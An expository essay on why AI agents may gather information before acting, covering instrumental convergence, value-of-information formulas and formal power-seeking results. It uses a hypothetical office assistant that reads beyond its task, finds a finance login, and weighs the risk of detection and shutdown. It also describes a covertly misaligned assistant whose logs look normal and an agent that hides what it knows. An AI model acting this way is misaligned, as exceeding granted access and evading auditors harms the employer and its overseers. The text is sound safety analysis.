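# Safety risks of AI systems that acquire information before acting

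## What it means for an AI system to gather information before it acts

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Information acquisition is any step an agent takes to learn something, whether by reading, searching, asking or probing. Nearly every useful agent does some of this before it does anything else. Writers on AI safety have paid attention to this behavior because almost any goal, harmless or dangerous, seems to give an agent a reason to gather information, and because an agent that knows more can usually do more.

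An employee asks an office assistant that runs on a language model to schedule a one-hour budget meeting with four colleagues next week. Before it proposes a time, the assistant reads the employee's whole mailbox, looks up the four colleagues in the staff directory and goes through a shared drive. Then it sends an invitation for Wednesday at ten, and everyone accepts. By then it has learned that one colleague is away on Thursday and that another never answers before nine. It has also come across a password-reset link, a draft plan for redundancies and a spreadsheet that contains the login for the finance system. No one has been harmed, but the safety question is whether the reading itself was a cause for concern.

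### Observing, choosing, acting

Textbooks describe an agent as a function that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns an action. After each action, the world changes, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats. An agent can therefore respond differently to two situations only if its observations differ between them. For example, an assistant that has never seen the leave calendar will send the same invitation whether or not a colleague is on holiday. An agent acquires information when it acts to improve the observations it will use for a later choice.

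Some ways of gathering information change more than others. When the assistant reads a file, it changes nothing in the office except a line in an access log. A search also changes little, but the query can reveal what the agent is looking for. Asking people questions takes up their time and also informs them (a colleague who is asked "are you free on Wednesday?" now knows that a meeting is coming). Probing a system means testing how it responds, for instance by trying to open a folder to find out whether the permissions allow it. An experiment is both learning and acting, because the agent changes something and watches the result, as when the assistant sends a tentative invitation to see who declines.

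*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) distinguishes information, which concerns the observations an agent receives from its environment, from control, which concerns the actions the agent takes on that environment. On this account, an agent can increase its knowledge by adding sensors, such as cameras, or by raising their resolution. For a software agent, the closest equivalent to adding a sensor is gaining a new permission.

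Most information acquisition is ordinary, authorised work. The employer deliberately connected the assistant to the mailbox, and the employee would be annoyed to get a meeting on a day when half the group is away. An assistant that looked at nothing would do its job worse, and it might not be safer, since it would act without knowing the relevant facts. But an assistant may have permission to read more than its task requires. This task required five calendars, including the employee's own, but the permissions also covered thousands of messages and a shared drive, and the assistant used that extra access. Security engineers guard against such excess with the principle of *least privilege*, which gives a program only the access its task needs.

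### Final goals and instrumental goals

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Suppose the assistant's final goal is a meeting time that suits everyone. Finding out who is on leave is then an instrumental goal, and the assistant would drop it the moment somebody handed over the leave calendar. (Whether a present-day language model has anything as tidy as a final goal is open to doubt. The distinction is an idealisation, and a useful one as long as nobody forgets that.)

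People often enjoy learning for its own sake, which makes them a confusing guide to why an AI system would gather information. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a standard thought experiment about an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips. The agent would not need curiosity. It would estimate the *value of information*, which is how much learning something before choosing would raise its expected utility. Expected utility is how well things turn out by the standard of the agent's goal, averaged over what might happen. If a fact could lead to more paperclips, the agent would have a reason to learn it. On this account, human curiosity is a separate drive that natural selection added. Arbital compares the mistake of expecting a special module for every instrumental goal to the belief that air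 travellers must enjoy buying tickets, when they buy them to get somewhere.

Explicit calculation may not be necessary either. Arbital describes a second route, using computing power as the example. Programmers give a system more computing power, the system does better, and training then reinforces whatever behaviour went with the improvement. The same could happen with reading. If assistants that read widely book better meetings, and training rewards better meetings, training may produce an assistant that reads widely without having worked out why reading is useful.

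### Instrumental convergence

A *convergent instrumental goal* is an instrumental goal that is useful for a very wide range of final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that such goals exist and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them, even when their final goals are very different.

The idea entered the AI safety literature through a conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. In it, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He also argued that an agent can serve almost any goal better with more space, time, matter and free energy, because computation and physical action both require them.

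The abstract of Omohundro's 2008 paper includes a drive for systems to model their own operation, but no separate drive to learn about the outside world. But the reasoning for self-modelling is a clear case of gathering information before acting. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, explains that a change to a system's own software affects everything the system does afterwards. A good change benefits the system forever, while a change that subtly alters its goal does lasting damage by its current standards. The system therefore has a strong reason to understand itself in detail before it changes its software.

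Five years after the paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explicitly named information as something AI systems would seek. Its example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot would benefit from computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors to learn from. Omohundro wrote that systems in general would have a motive to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". The list deliberately does not separate lawful from unlawful means, because a goal about chess gives the robot no reason to avoid spying. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes agents that act to make observations even when others consider the information secret.

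Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard wording. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, he pointed out, though filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies. He paired the thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer cannot infer an agent's final goal from its intelligence. Instrumental convergence makes the agent somewhat more predictable, because the observer can guess at its intermediate steps without knowing its final goal.

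Information gets one sentence in Bostrom's main argument. Better reasoning improves decisions, and for similar reasons "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". He then spends rather more space on the exceptions:

- An agent with reliable expert advice to hand may have little use for knowledge of its own.
- Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, and an agent may prefer to go without it at that price.
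- Some final goals include being ignorant of certain facts.
- An agent may do better in its dealings with others by not knowing something, for instance where it has to make a credible commitment.

Each exception can also occur in the office. An assistant that can ask a well-informed secretary has less reason to read the mailbox, and one that pays for every page it processes has a reason to stop early.

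Bostrom discusses resources separately and expects much greater demand for them, at least from a superintelligence with mature technology and no rivals. His example of how a modest goal could still consume many resources involves gathering information. An agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing as long as no other action has higher expected utility. Bostrom adds that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that acquiring them is not worthwhile.

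Omohundro thus treats information as a resource, while Bostrom places it alongside intelligence. Bostrom's classification seems better for questions of safety. An agent that takes money or electricity leaves less for everyone else, but the assistant can read the entire mailbox without removing any messages. Any danger from gathering information must therefore come mainly from what the agent can do afterwards.

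Both authors describe a default that allows exceptions. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a later post on Omohundro's site, reduces the resource argument to a conditional, which says that if the goal is good chess and more resources help with it, the system should try to get more resources. Likewise, if the assistant's goal is a good meeting time and more information helps, it should try to get more information. Arbital adds that a step must be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Similarly, reading the whole mailbox is better than booking at random, but four short messages to four colleagues might be better still. How far the thesis survives a formal treatment is disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) derives a result that covers information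 acquisition, while Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask which of the supposed tendencies follow.

### Capability, access and propensity

Three more terms help describe what might be dangerous about the assistant. *Capability* is what a system can do if it tries, given the means. The assistant may be able to work out from a year of email who approves payments, or to write a message that people would believe came from the finance director. *Access* is the data, tools and permissions a system can reach in a given deployment (some official texts call these "affordances"). This assistant can read the mailbox, the directory and the shared drive, and it can send invitations. *Propensity* is how likely a system is to behave in a given way when it is able to. An example is how often, in a thousand scheduling requests, the assistant opens a folder of salary records that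 it can open but doesn't need.

Capability, access and propensity can change separately. Two companies may install the same model, with the same capability, and only one of them may connect it to the payroll system. An administrator can widen access in an afternoon without changing the model. Propensity is harder to measure because it can be observed only when the model has both the capability and the access. If an assistant has never opened a payroll file because it lacks permission, its clean record doesn't show what it would do with permission. Testing is also complicated by *evaluation awareness*, which is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested. An assistant that behaves well in a mock office may therefore behave differently in a real one.

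### The argument in three claims

With these terms the case for treating information gathering as a safety concern of its own comes down to three claims.

1. Most goals give an agent a reason to gather information.
2. Information that an agent has gathered can later give it control.
3. An agent's behaviour while it gathers information says little about its goal, so evaluation should look at capability and access.

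The opening claim applies the convergence thesis to knowledge. It is a claim about reasons, and an agent can have a reason that it overlooks or that other considerations outweigh. It also doesn't specify how much information the agent has a reason to gather, or what kind. Few would dispute that the assistant has a reason to check the calendars, but the safety concern depends on something closer to the much stronger claim that it has a reason to read everything it can reach.

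The claim about control depends on the difference between two terms that people often confuse. *Power* is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and *control* is the ability to determine what state a system or person ends up in. If the finance system login in the spreadsheet still works, and the assistant can reach that system over the network, the assistant can use the login to decide whether a payment goes out. This gives the assistant control over one system and widens its power. Without the network connection, the assistant has learned the login but gained neither control nor power. The claim is therefore that information *can* give control, and the interesting question is when it does.

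If most goals lead to the same preparations, then the preparations do little to tell one goal from another. Suppose two AI assistants work in the same office. One aims only to book good meetings, while the other has a final goal that its makers never intended and books good meetings to keep its place in the company. Both read the mailbox, the directory and the drive, both book Wednesday at ten, and their access logs are identical. Arbital has a similar story about a traveller who finds enormous pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can infer that something intelligent built them to transport material and energy efficiently, but not what the builders were making.

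The recommendation is to assess what the assistant could do with its present abilities and permissions, rather than wait for it to do something hostile. This needs further argument, because capability and access might be as hard to assess as goals, or every assistant useful enough to be worth installing might fail the assessment.

The claims also depend on one another to different degrees. If only a few unusual goals gave an agent reason to read widely, wide reading would be an informative warning sign. If gathered information seldom led to control, the assistant's reading would mainly raise privacy questions. Someone could also accept that agents have reason to read widely and that a stolen login is dangerous, but still think monitoring should focus on whether the assistant ever tries to use the login.

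## How much a piece of information is worth to an agent

An agent gains from learning something only if the knowledge could improve what it does next. The value of information puts a number on that gain:

VoI = E_y[max_a E(u | a, y)] − max_a E(u | a)

Here *a* is an action, *u* is utility and *y* is what the agent might observe. E(u | a) is the expected utility of an action given the agent's current beliefs, and max_a gives the highest value over all actions, so the term after the minus sign is the most utility the agent can expect without looking. E(u | a, y) is the expected utility of an action once the agent has observed y. The agent picks the best action for each possible observation, and E_y averages the results, weighting each by how likely the agent now thinks that observation is, so the agent can do the whole calculation before it looks.

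Suppose the office assistant is deciding whether to send its invitation for Wednesday at ten. Call S the state in which all four colleagues can come. Sending is worth +10 if S holds and −10 if it doesn't, because somebody then has to undo the booking and apologise. Doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant puts the probability of S at 0.6.

- **Acting blind.** Sending is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. That beats 0, so the assistant sends.
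- **Perfect information.** If the calendars settle the matter, the assistant sends only when S holds, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Reading the calendars is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4.
- **An imperfect test.** A secretary gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever state holds. She says yes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. After a yes, the probability of S is 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and sending is worth about 7.14. After a no, it is about 0.27, and the assistant does better to do nothing. The average is 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 0 = 4, so asking her is worth 2.

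No information about Wednesday can be worth more than 4 to the assistant in this decision, and further sources add less than the first. A receptionist who is as accurate as the secretary, and makes her mistakes independently, adds only 0.32. If the secretary has said yes and the receptionist then says no, the probability returns to 0.6 and the assistant still sends.

If the secretary had been right only 55% of the time, her answer would have been worth nothing, because a no would have lowered the probability of S only from 0.6 to 0.55 and the assistant would still have sent. But weak sources can be worth more together than apart. Two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time are worth nothing individually, but the pair is worth 0.48 because the assistant should hold back if both advise against Wednesday. Someone who assessed the value of each file separately could therefore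 underestimate the assistant's reason to read them.

### Good's theorem

None of these sources had a negative value because free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the result to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes an earlier version in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

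The proof takes a few lines. Let b be the action the agent would choose blind. Whatever the agent observes, it can still choose b, so for every observation y:

max_a E(u | a, y) ≥ E(u | b, y)

Averaging both sides over y turns the left side into the expected utility of looking first. The right side becomes E(u | b), because an agent's expectations after looking, averaged over everything it might see, equal its expectation before looking. E(u | b) is the highest expected utility the agent can get without looking, so the value of information is at least zero. It is greater than zero if the agent thinks it might see something that would make another action better than b.

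An agent can always ignore what it learns. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the choice of whether to learn something before acting to a government's choice between setting one tax regime for the whole country and setting the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't do worse by the government's own measure, since the government could still pick the same regime everywhere.

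The guarantee covers only expected utility, so an agent can still end up worse off after learning something true. In an example from Pettigrew, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without more information, the agent stays in, because going out is worth 7 on average. If it learns that there is no rain, the expected value of going out rises to 10, so it goes out. If the day is windy, it gets 6 instead of the 8 it would have got by staying in. Finding out whether it is raining was still worthwhile in advance, because it raises expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

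Good's proof assumes that the observation is free, that making it does not change the facts the decision depends on, and that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms points out the second assumption and illustrates it with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, he is sure the match is dry because he lit it earlier to check, which used it up.

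An agent can benefit from a fact without knowing it. Ahmed and Salow argue that the sound advice behind Good's theorem is to make one's action depend on the true answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. The usual way to do that is to look, but a gambler could instead program a computer to place a bet according to a fact the gambler never learns. Likewise, the office assistant could set a rule in the calendar software that sends the invitation only if everyone is free, and so get the full benefit of 4 without reading any calendars.

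### Which facts an agent can gain from knowing

The formula needs probabilities and payoffs, which are unknown for most real systems. It is often easier to say which things affect which. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses this knowledge to work out which facts an agent could gain from observing. It represents the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of nodes joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A decision node represents the agent's choice, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and the remaining nodes represent facts about the world. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision node means that the agent observes that fact before it chooses.

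A fact is worth observing only if it carries news about utility that the agent doesn't already have. Whether news can travel along a path in the diagram depends on what the agent already observes:

- In a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y), X carries news about Y unless the agent already observes W.
- In a collider (X → W ← Y), X carries news about Y only if the agent observes W or something that W affects. Burglars and earthquakes both set off alarms. They are otherwise unrelated, but once an alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

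Two nodes are *d-separated* if no path between them can carry information. The criterion applies to any fact that the decision does not affect, once an arrow is drawn from that fact to the decision. The fact can have positive value exactly when it is not d-separated from the utility that the decision influences, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

In the paper's main example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' university grades, and the model's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. The diagram assumes that race affects which high school a student attends, that the high school affects the quality of the student's education, and that education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The model observes each applicant's high school and gender. The high school is worth observing because it is connected to accuracy by a path through education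 and the grade, and nothing the model observes blocks that path. Gender has no value to the model because the only path from gender to accuracy runs through the model's own prediction, which the criterion holds fixed.

The same test can be applied to race, which the model does not observe. As long as the model sees the high school, race adds nothing, because the high school lies on the only path from race to the grade. If the university removes the high school from the inputs, that path opens and race becomes worth knowing as a substitute. Withholding one piece of information can thus give an agent a reason to look for another. (The predictions can still vary with race through the high school, a matter that Everitt and colleagues treat separately as a *response incentive*, alongside *instrumental control incentives*, which concern what an agent gains by influencing something.)

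An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), describes a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on a step count from a fitness tracker. The right amount depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't measure, so the step count is a useful proxy. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count is redundant because it adds no new information. The system would also benefit from observing the physical activity directly. The criterion therefore covers information that an agent can't yet access, and helps designers find the information that needs extra protection.

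Knowing colleagues' leave dates clearly helps the office assistant schedule a successful meeting. The draft redundancy plan may help too, since a colleague who is about to lose their job may not come. The finance login doesn't help as long as the assistant is only deciding when to hold the meeting.

A diagram alone can't show how much a fact is worth. A fact that the criterion rules out is worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. Any other fact would have value under some probabilities and payoffs, though perhaps very little. The result also covers only a single decision, and the answer about the login depends heavily on that. An assistant that may later have to pay for a venue could gain from knowing the login now. Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem extends to agents unsure which decision they will face, provided they also take into account what they learn from facing it. Fewer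 facts will be worthless to an agent with many possible tasks ahead of it than to an agent with one.

### When information is worth nothing, or less than nothing

In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler reports as lore the traditional view among decision theorists that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem are really due to hidden costs of learning. This is right in many cases. An agent can subtract the expected cost of looking from the value of the information and look only if the result is positive. Asking the secretary is worth 2, so the assistant should ask if the interruption costs 1 but not if it costs 3. The cost of looking also includes the value of what the agent could have done with the time instead.

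Real AI agents face such drawbacks too, since reading takes computing power and users dislike waiting. But software reads quickly and efficiently, so these may be too small to stop an agent from opening one more file. The risk of detection can matter more. Suppose the finance login were worth 3 to an assistant, and opening the file carried a 2% chance that an auditor would notice and shut the assistant down, a loss of 200. The expected loss would be 4, so the assistant would leave the file alone. If the chance of detection fell to 1%, the expected loss would be 2, and the assistant would open the file. This restraint depends on the agent's goals and beliefs, since the risk would not deter an agent that doesn't mind being shut down or doesn't know about the auditor.

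Irrelevant information has zero value to an agent, so the agent has no reason to seek it or avoid it. If reading has no downside for an assistant, it can open every file and lose nothing by its own standards. Even a small downside would give it a reason to leave irrelevant files unopened. For real agents, some information is irrelevant to any narrow task, but its zero value is a weak safeguard unless reading has a downside.

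Information can have negative value if the agent misinterprets it. Pettigrew gives the example of a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. The agent may take a gamble that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. On average the gamble loses a third of a unit, so the agent declines. Now suppose it first asks the owner, who answers "rose or teal" if the handkerchief is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Every answer is true, but an agent that takes the answers at face value will think teal has a probability of one half whichever answer it hears. It will therefore always accept the losing gamble, and would have done better not to ask. An agent that knew how the owner chose his answers would avoid this mistake, because it would know that "teal or ochre" always means ochre. Real AI agents read text that other people wrote for their own purposes,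 so this problem probably affects them often. It gives them a reason to avoid information only if they know they are likely to misread it.

#### Agents that avoid risk

Good's theorem holds under ordinary risk aversion, since a person who values a second thousand dollars less than the first can still maximise expected utility. The theorem can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, beyond what their utilities reflect. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argued that it can be rational to decline further evidence when the risk of being misled outweighs the likely gains.

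Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, describe an agent choosing between a sure $1,000 and a gamble on a lottery with 100 tickets. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2–11 and $1,000 on the rest. The agent values money in proportion to its amount. It values a gamble by starting with the worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. The gamble is then worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about $990, so the agent prefers the sure $1,000. If it could learn for free that its ticket was among the first eleven, it would value the gamble at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and switch to it. If it learned that its ticket was not among them, both options would pay $1,000. Finding out would therefore give the agent the same payoff as the gamble on every ticket, and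 because it currently prefers the sure $1,000 to the gamble, it turns down the free information.

Buchak suggested that such a refusal might serve the agent's practical goals but still be a fault in it as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that if this kind of risk avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can also be right for an agent that cares only about accurate beliefs. They leave open whether to accept that conclusion or reject this kind of risk avoidance. The agent can also avoid the problem by deciding on the sure $1,000 beforehand and sticking to that plan whatever it learns.

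Agents that treat their own choices as evidence about the world can refuse free information too. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem as an example. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Before the agent chooses, the predictor offers it a look inside the opaque box. The agent knows that after looking it would take both boxes, whatever it saw. Looking would therefore be evidence that the predictor had left the opaque box empty, so the agent declines.

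It is unclear whether real AI agents resemble either of these. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes the substantive assumption that agents maximise expected utility, and its author doubts the argument that optimisation would eliminate agents that don't. But avoiding risk would not make an agent uninterested in all information. If the office assistant used the same squared weights, acting without reading the calendars would be worth −2.8, so it would do nothing and get 0. Reading them first would be worth 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, so it would want to read them almost as much as before.

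#### Being known to know

Good's theorem concerns an agent whose surroundings do not react to what it knows, but in games the other players do. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, cite games with a first-mover advantage, in which the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move.

Suppose a buyer's assistant and a supplier's assistant are negotiating where to meet. Each can insist on its own office or offer to meet halfway. If both insist, they don't meet and each gets 0. If both offer, each gets 2. If only one insists, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. When neither can see the other's choice, in one equilibrium each insists half the time and gets 1.5 on average. Now suppose the supplier's assistant chooses first, knowing that the buyer's assistant will see its choice. It insists, and the buyer's assistant does best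 by offering to meet halfway, which gets it 1. The buyer's assistant therefore gets 0.5 less than it averaged when it couldn't see the supplier's choice.

If the buyer's assistant could see the choice secretly, the supplier's assistant would still insist half the time. The buyer's assistant would give way when the other insisted and insist when the other offered, averaging 2. So the information is worth −0.5 when the other side knows the buyer's assistant has it, and +0.5 when it doesn't.

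Better information can also be a disadvantage when neither player sees the other's move. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) shows that in some games the better-informed player gets the lower payoff because, although it is surer of the facts, it may be less sure what its rival will do.

This exception applies to AI agents that bargain with people or other agents, but it may not make them gather less information. An agent may do better not to look when the other side can see what it reads, but an agent that can hide what it knows has a reason to gather the information and conceal it.

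## Whether most goals lead an agent to seek information

Reading the calendars is worth 4 to the office assistant because it wants a well-attended meeting. An assistant with a different goal would value reading them differently, perhaps at zero. Anyone who claims that *most* goals give an agent a reason to gather information has to reason about agents whose goals are unknown. Christian Tarsney attempts this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He mainly asks whether such agents would seek power, but he treats gathering information as one way of gaining it.

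### Agents with random goals

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do wherever it has a choice, and each strategy results in a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome. At any point in the tree, the agent therefore has a set of lotteries to choose from. An agent that maximises expected utility moves towards the part of the tree that contains the lottery it values most.

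Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random from any distribution that meets three conditions. First, the distribution must not favour any outcome, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. Second, it must not rule out any range of utility functions in advance. Third, it must give zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally, since such agents have no goal.

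A ranking of positions in the tree can then be a convergent instrumental goal in three strengths, depending on how a random agent chooses between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one:

- *Weak*: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other.
- *Strict*: the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- *Absolute*: the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

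On Tarsney's simplest definition of power, *inclusion*, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He states in Proposition 1 that power in this sense is strictly convergent. Extra lotteries never make an agent worse off, and for some utility functions one of them is the best available. The convergence is not absolute, because many agents will most want a lottery that both positions offer. Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random, so half of these agents take the less powerful position.

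*Interiority*, a more demanding definition, requires the larger set of lotteries to surround the smaller one. The agent can then take whichever lottery it would have picked from the smaller set and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another gains from this, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2).

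### What reading adds to an agent's options

Suppose an agent can learn something for free before choosing among several actions, and the same actions remain available afterward. Tarsney points out that the agent could still plan to take one particular action whatever it learns, which gives it exactly the same lottery over outcomes as taking that action without looking. Free information therefore never removes a lottery from the agent's options, and it may add some. This is the reasoning behind Good's theorem, applied to an agent's options instead of its utilities.

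The office assistant's decision can lead to a full meeting, a botched one or no meeting. Without the calendars, it can either send the invitation, which gives a 60% chance of a full meeting and a 40% chance of a botched one, or do nothing. Reading the calendars adds two plans. The assistant can send the invitation only if everyone is free, for a 60% chance of a full meeting and a 40% chance of none, or only if somebody is busy, for a 40% chance of a botched meeting and a 60% chance of none. Only a saboteur would want the last plan, but if the saboteur values a botched meeting at +10, a full one at −10 and none at 0, reading the calendars is worth 4 to it, the same as it is to the helpful assistant.

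Reading the calendars changes the decision only for agents that rank "no meeting" between the other two outcomes. Leaving ties aside, that is a third of random agents. The rest would either always send the invitation or never send it, so they gain nothing from reading and choose at random whether to do it. Half of them read, which brings the total to two thirds of random agents and fits Proposition 1. But if reading has any drawback for the agent, the indifferent agents stop, and at most a third still read. Even a slight drawback can therefore overturn a "more likely than not" result that assumes there is none.

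The result is more robust when an agent knows little about what its actions do. Suppose the assistant opens an unfamiliar program with three unlabelled buttons. One sends a draft, one archives it and one deletes it. The assistant has no idea which is which, so each outcome has a probability of one third whatever it presses. If it reads the manual first, it can bring about any of the three. The lottery it faced without the manual lies in the interior of the set of lotteries it can now choose from, so Proposition 2 applies. Every agent that cares what happens to the draft gains from the manual and would give up something or take some risk to read it. Convergence is therefore strongest for basic knowledge of how an environment works, and weaker for a particular fact that matters to only some goals.

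The argument needs the same idealisations as Good's theorem, and the agent must also be certain that its goals will not change. Tarsney accepts that real choices involve trade-offs and that inclusion or interiority will rarely, if ever, rank the options. He defends the argument on the grounds that Good's theorem is still informative even though information is almost never literally free.

### Choices that power cannot rank

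Tarsney also proves a negative result. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. *Exclude* lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. *Boost* lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers Exclude, which rules out the disaster, whereas Boost leaves an 8% chance of it. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers Boost, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Which option a random agent is likelier to choose depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, and Tarsney's assumptions don't determine which they are. His Proposition 5 generalises this by showing that no ranking that covers every pair of positions can be a convergent instrumental goal, even in the weak sense, and also be strictly convergent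 wherever it puts one position above another.

The same problem arises when the assistant has time to read only one of two files. One might help it avoid a quarrel with the finance director, and the other might help it get the best room. If neither file adds all the options that the other does, we can't rank them by inclusion. The theory predicts that an agent will read when reading is free. It predicts much less about what the agent will read or when it will stop, though the safety concern is largely about when it stops.

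Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about agents with a real chance of *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any goal makes such power attractive. He expects convergence to predict relatively little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to that power.

### Two earlier theorems leave information out

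Two earlier formal results often appear in support of instrumental convergence, but neither covers information.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies agents in a *Markov decision process*, where an agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each and always knows which state it is in. The paper measures a state's power by how well the best possible agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3.

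Their theorems compare branches of such a process. If one branch contains a relabelled copy of everything another offers, then, under certain conditions, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a dead end, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises long-run average reward avoids it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems assume an agent that always knows its state and already follows the best policy, so it has nothing left to learn. Turner and colleagues leave partly observable environments to future work.

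*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe of separate regions, where resources determine what the agent can do in each. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. If it can extract resources there without a net loss, and those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy involves extracting them. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. The proof covers the seizing of resources by an agent that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe as "more or less omniscient". They suggest that more limited agents might also seek computing power and the answers to hard logical questions, but they don't model this.

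### Gallow's objection

Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but he reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. One reason is that he describes outcomes in more detail. In the calendar example, a full meeting counts as the same outcome whether or not the assistant read the calendars first. Gallow calls this a *small-world* decision. In a *grand-world* decision, every outcome includes a record of how the agent got there, and the agent may care about that too. He argues that real decisions are grand-world, since an agent might prefer not to know something. Reading the calendars then rules out every outcome in which the assistant didn't read them, so inclusion never holds.

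In a one-off choice between two acts, Gallow shows that random desires are equally likely to favour either. He finds only three biases:

- An agent whose desires follow a normal distribution is likelier to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many simple decisions, an agent is likelier to keep its desires than to change them. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require even this.)
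- An agent is likelier to make choices that allow it more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, since an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. Reading a mailbox may do the same, but it also increases the number of plans available. Without reading the calendars, the assistant has two plans, to send or not to send. Reading them gives it four, because it can send or not send in response to each of two possible answers. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow noted that the bias against leaving things to chance and the bias towards having more plans can pull in opposite directions, and that it is hard to say which will be stronger in a given decision.

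In the three-button example, suppose the assistant cares about both what happens to the draft and whether it read the manual. This makes six outcomes, each with an independent random utility between 0 and 1. Pressing a button blind is worth the average of three utilities, while reading the manual first is worth the best of the other three. Reading first is better with probability 5/6, and in the small-world version it is always better. So there is still a clear bias towards information here, even when the assistant's preferences about reading are as strong and arbitrary as its preferences about everything else.

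Assuming that the utilities are independent also favours the sceptic. An agent that wants to send the draft will probably want to do so about as much whether or not it has read the manual, and the closer the two utilities are, the closer the result is to Tarsney's. An agent could still have a strong aversion to reading. On the parallel point about power, Tarsney argues that if nothing is known about an agent's preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. But developers have some influence over a system's preferences. If they could train an assistant to dislike reading files it doesn't need, they would create the kind of grand-world preference that Gallow has in mind.

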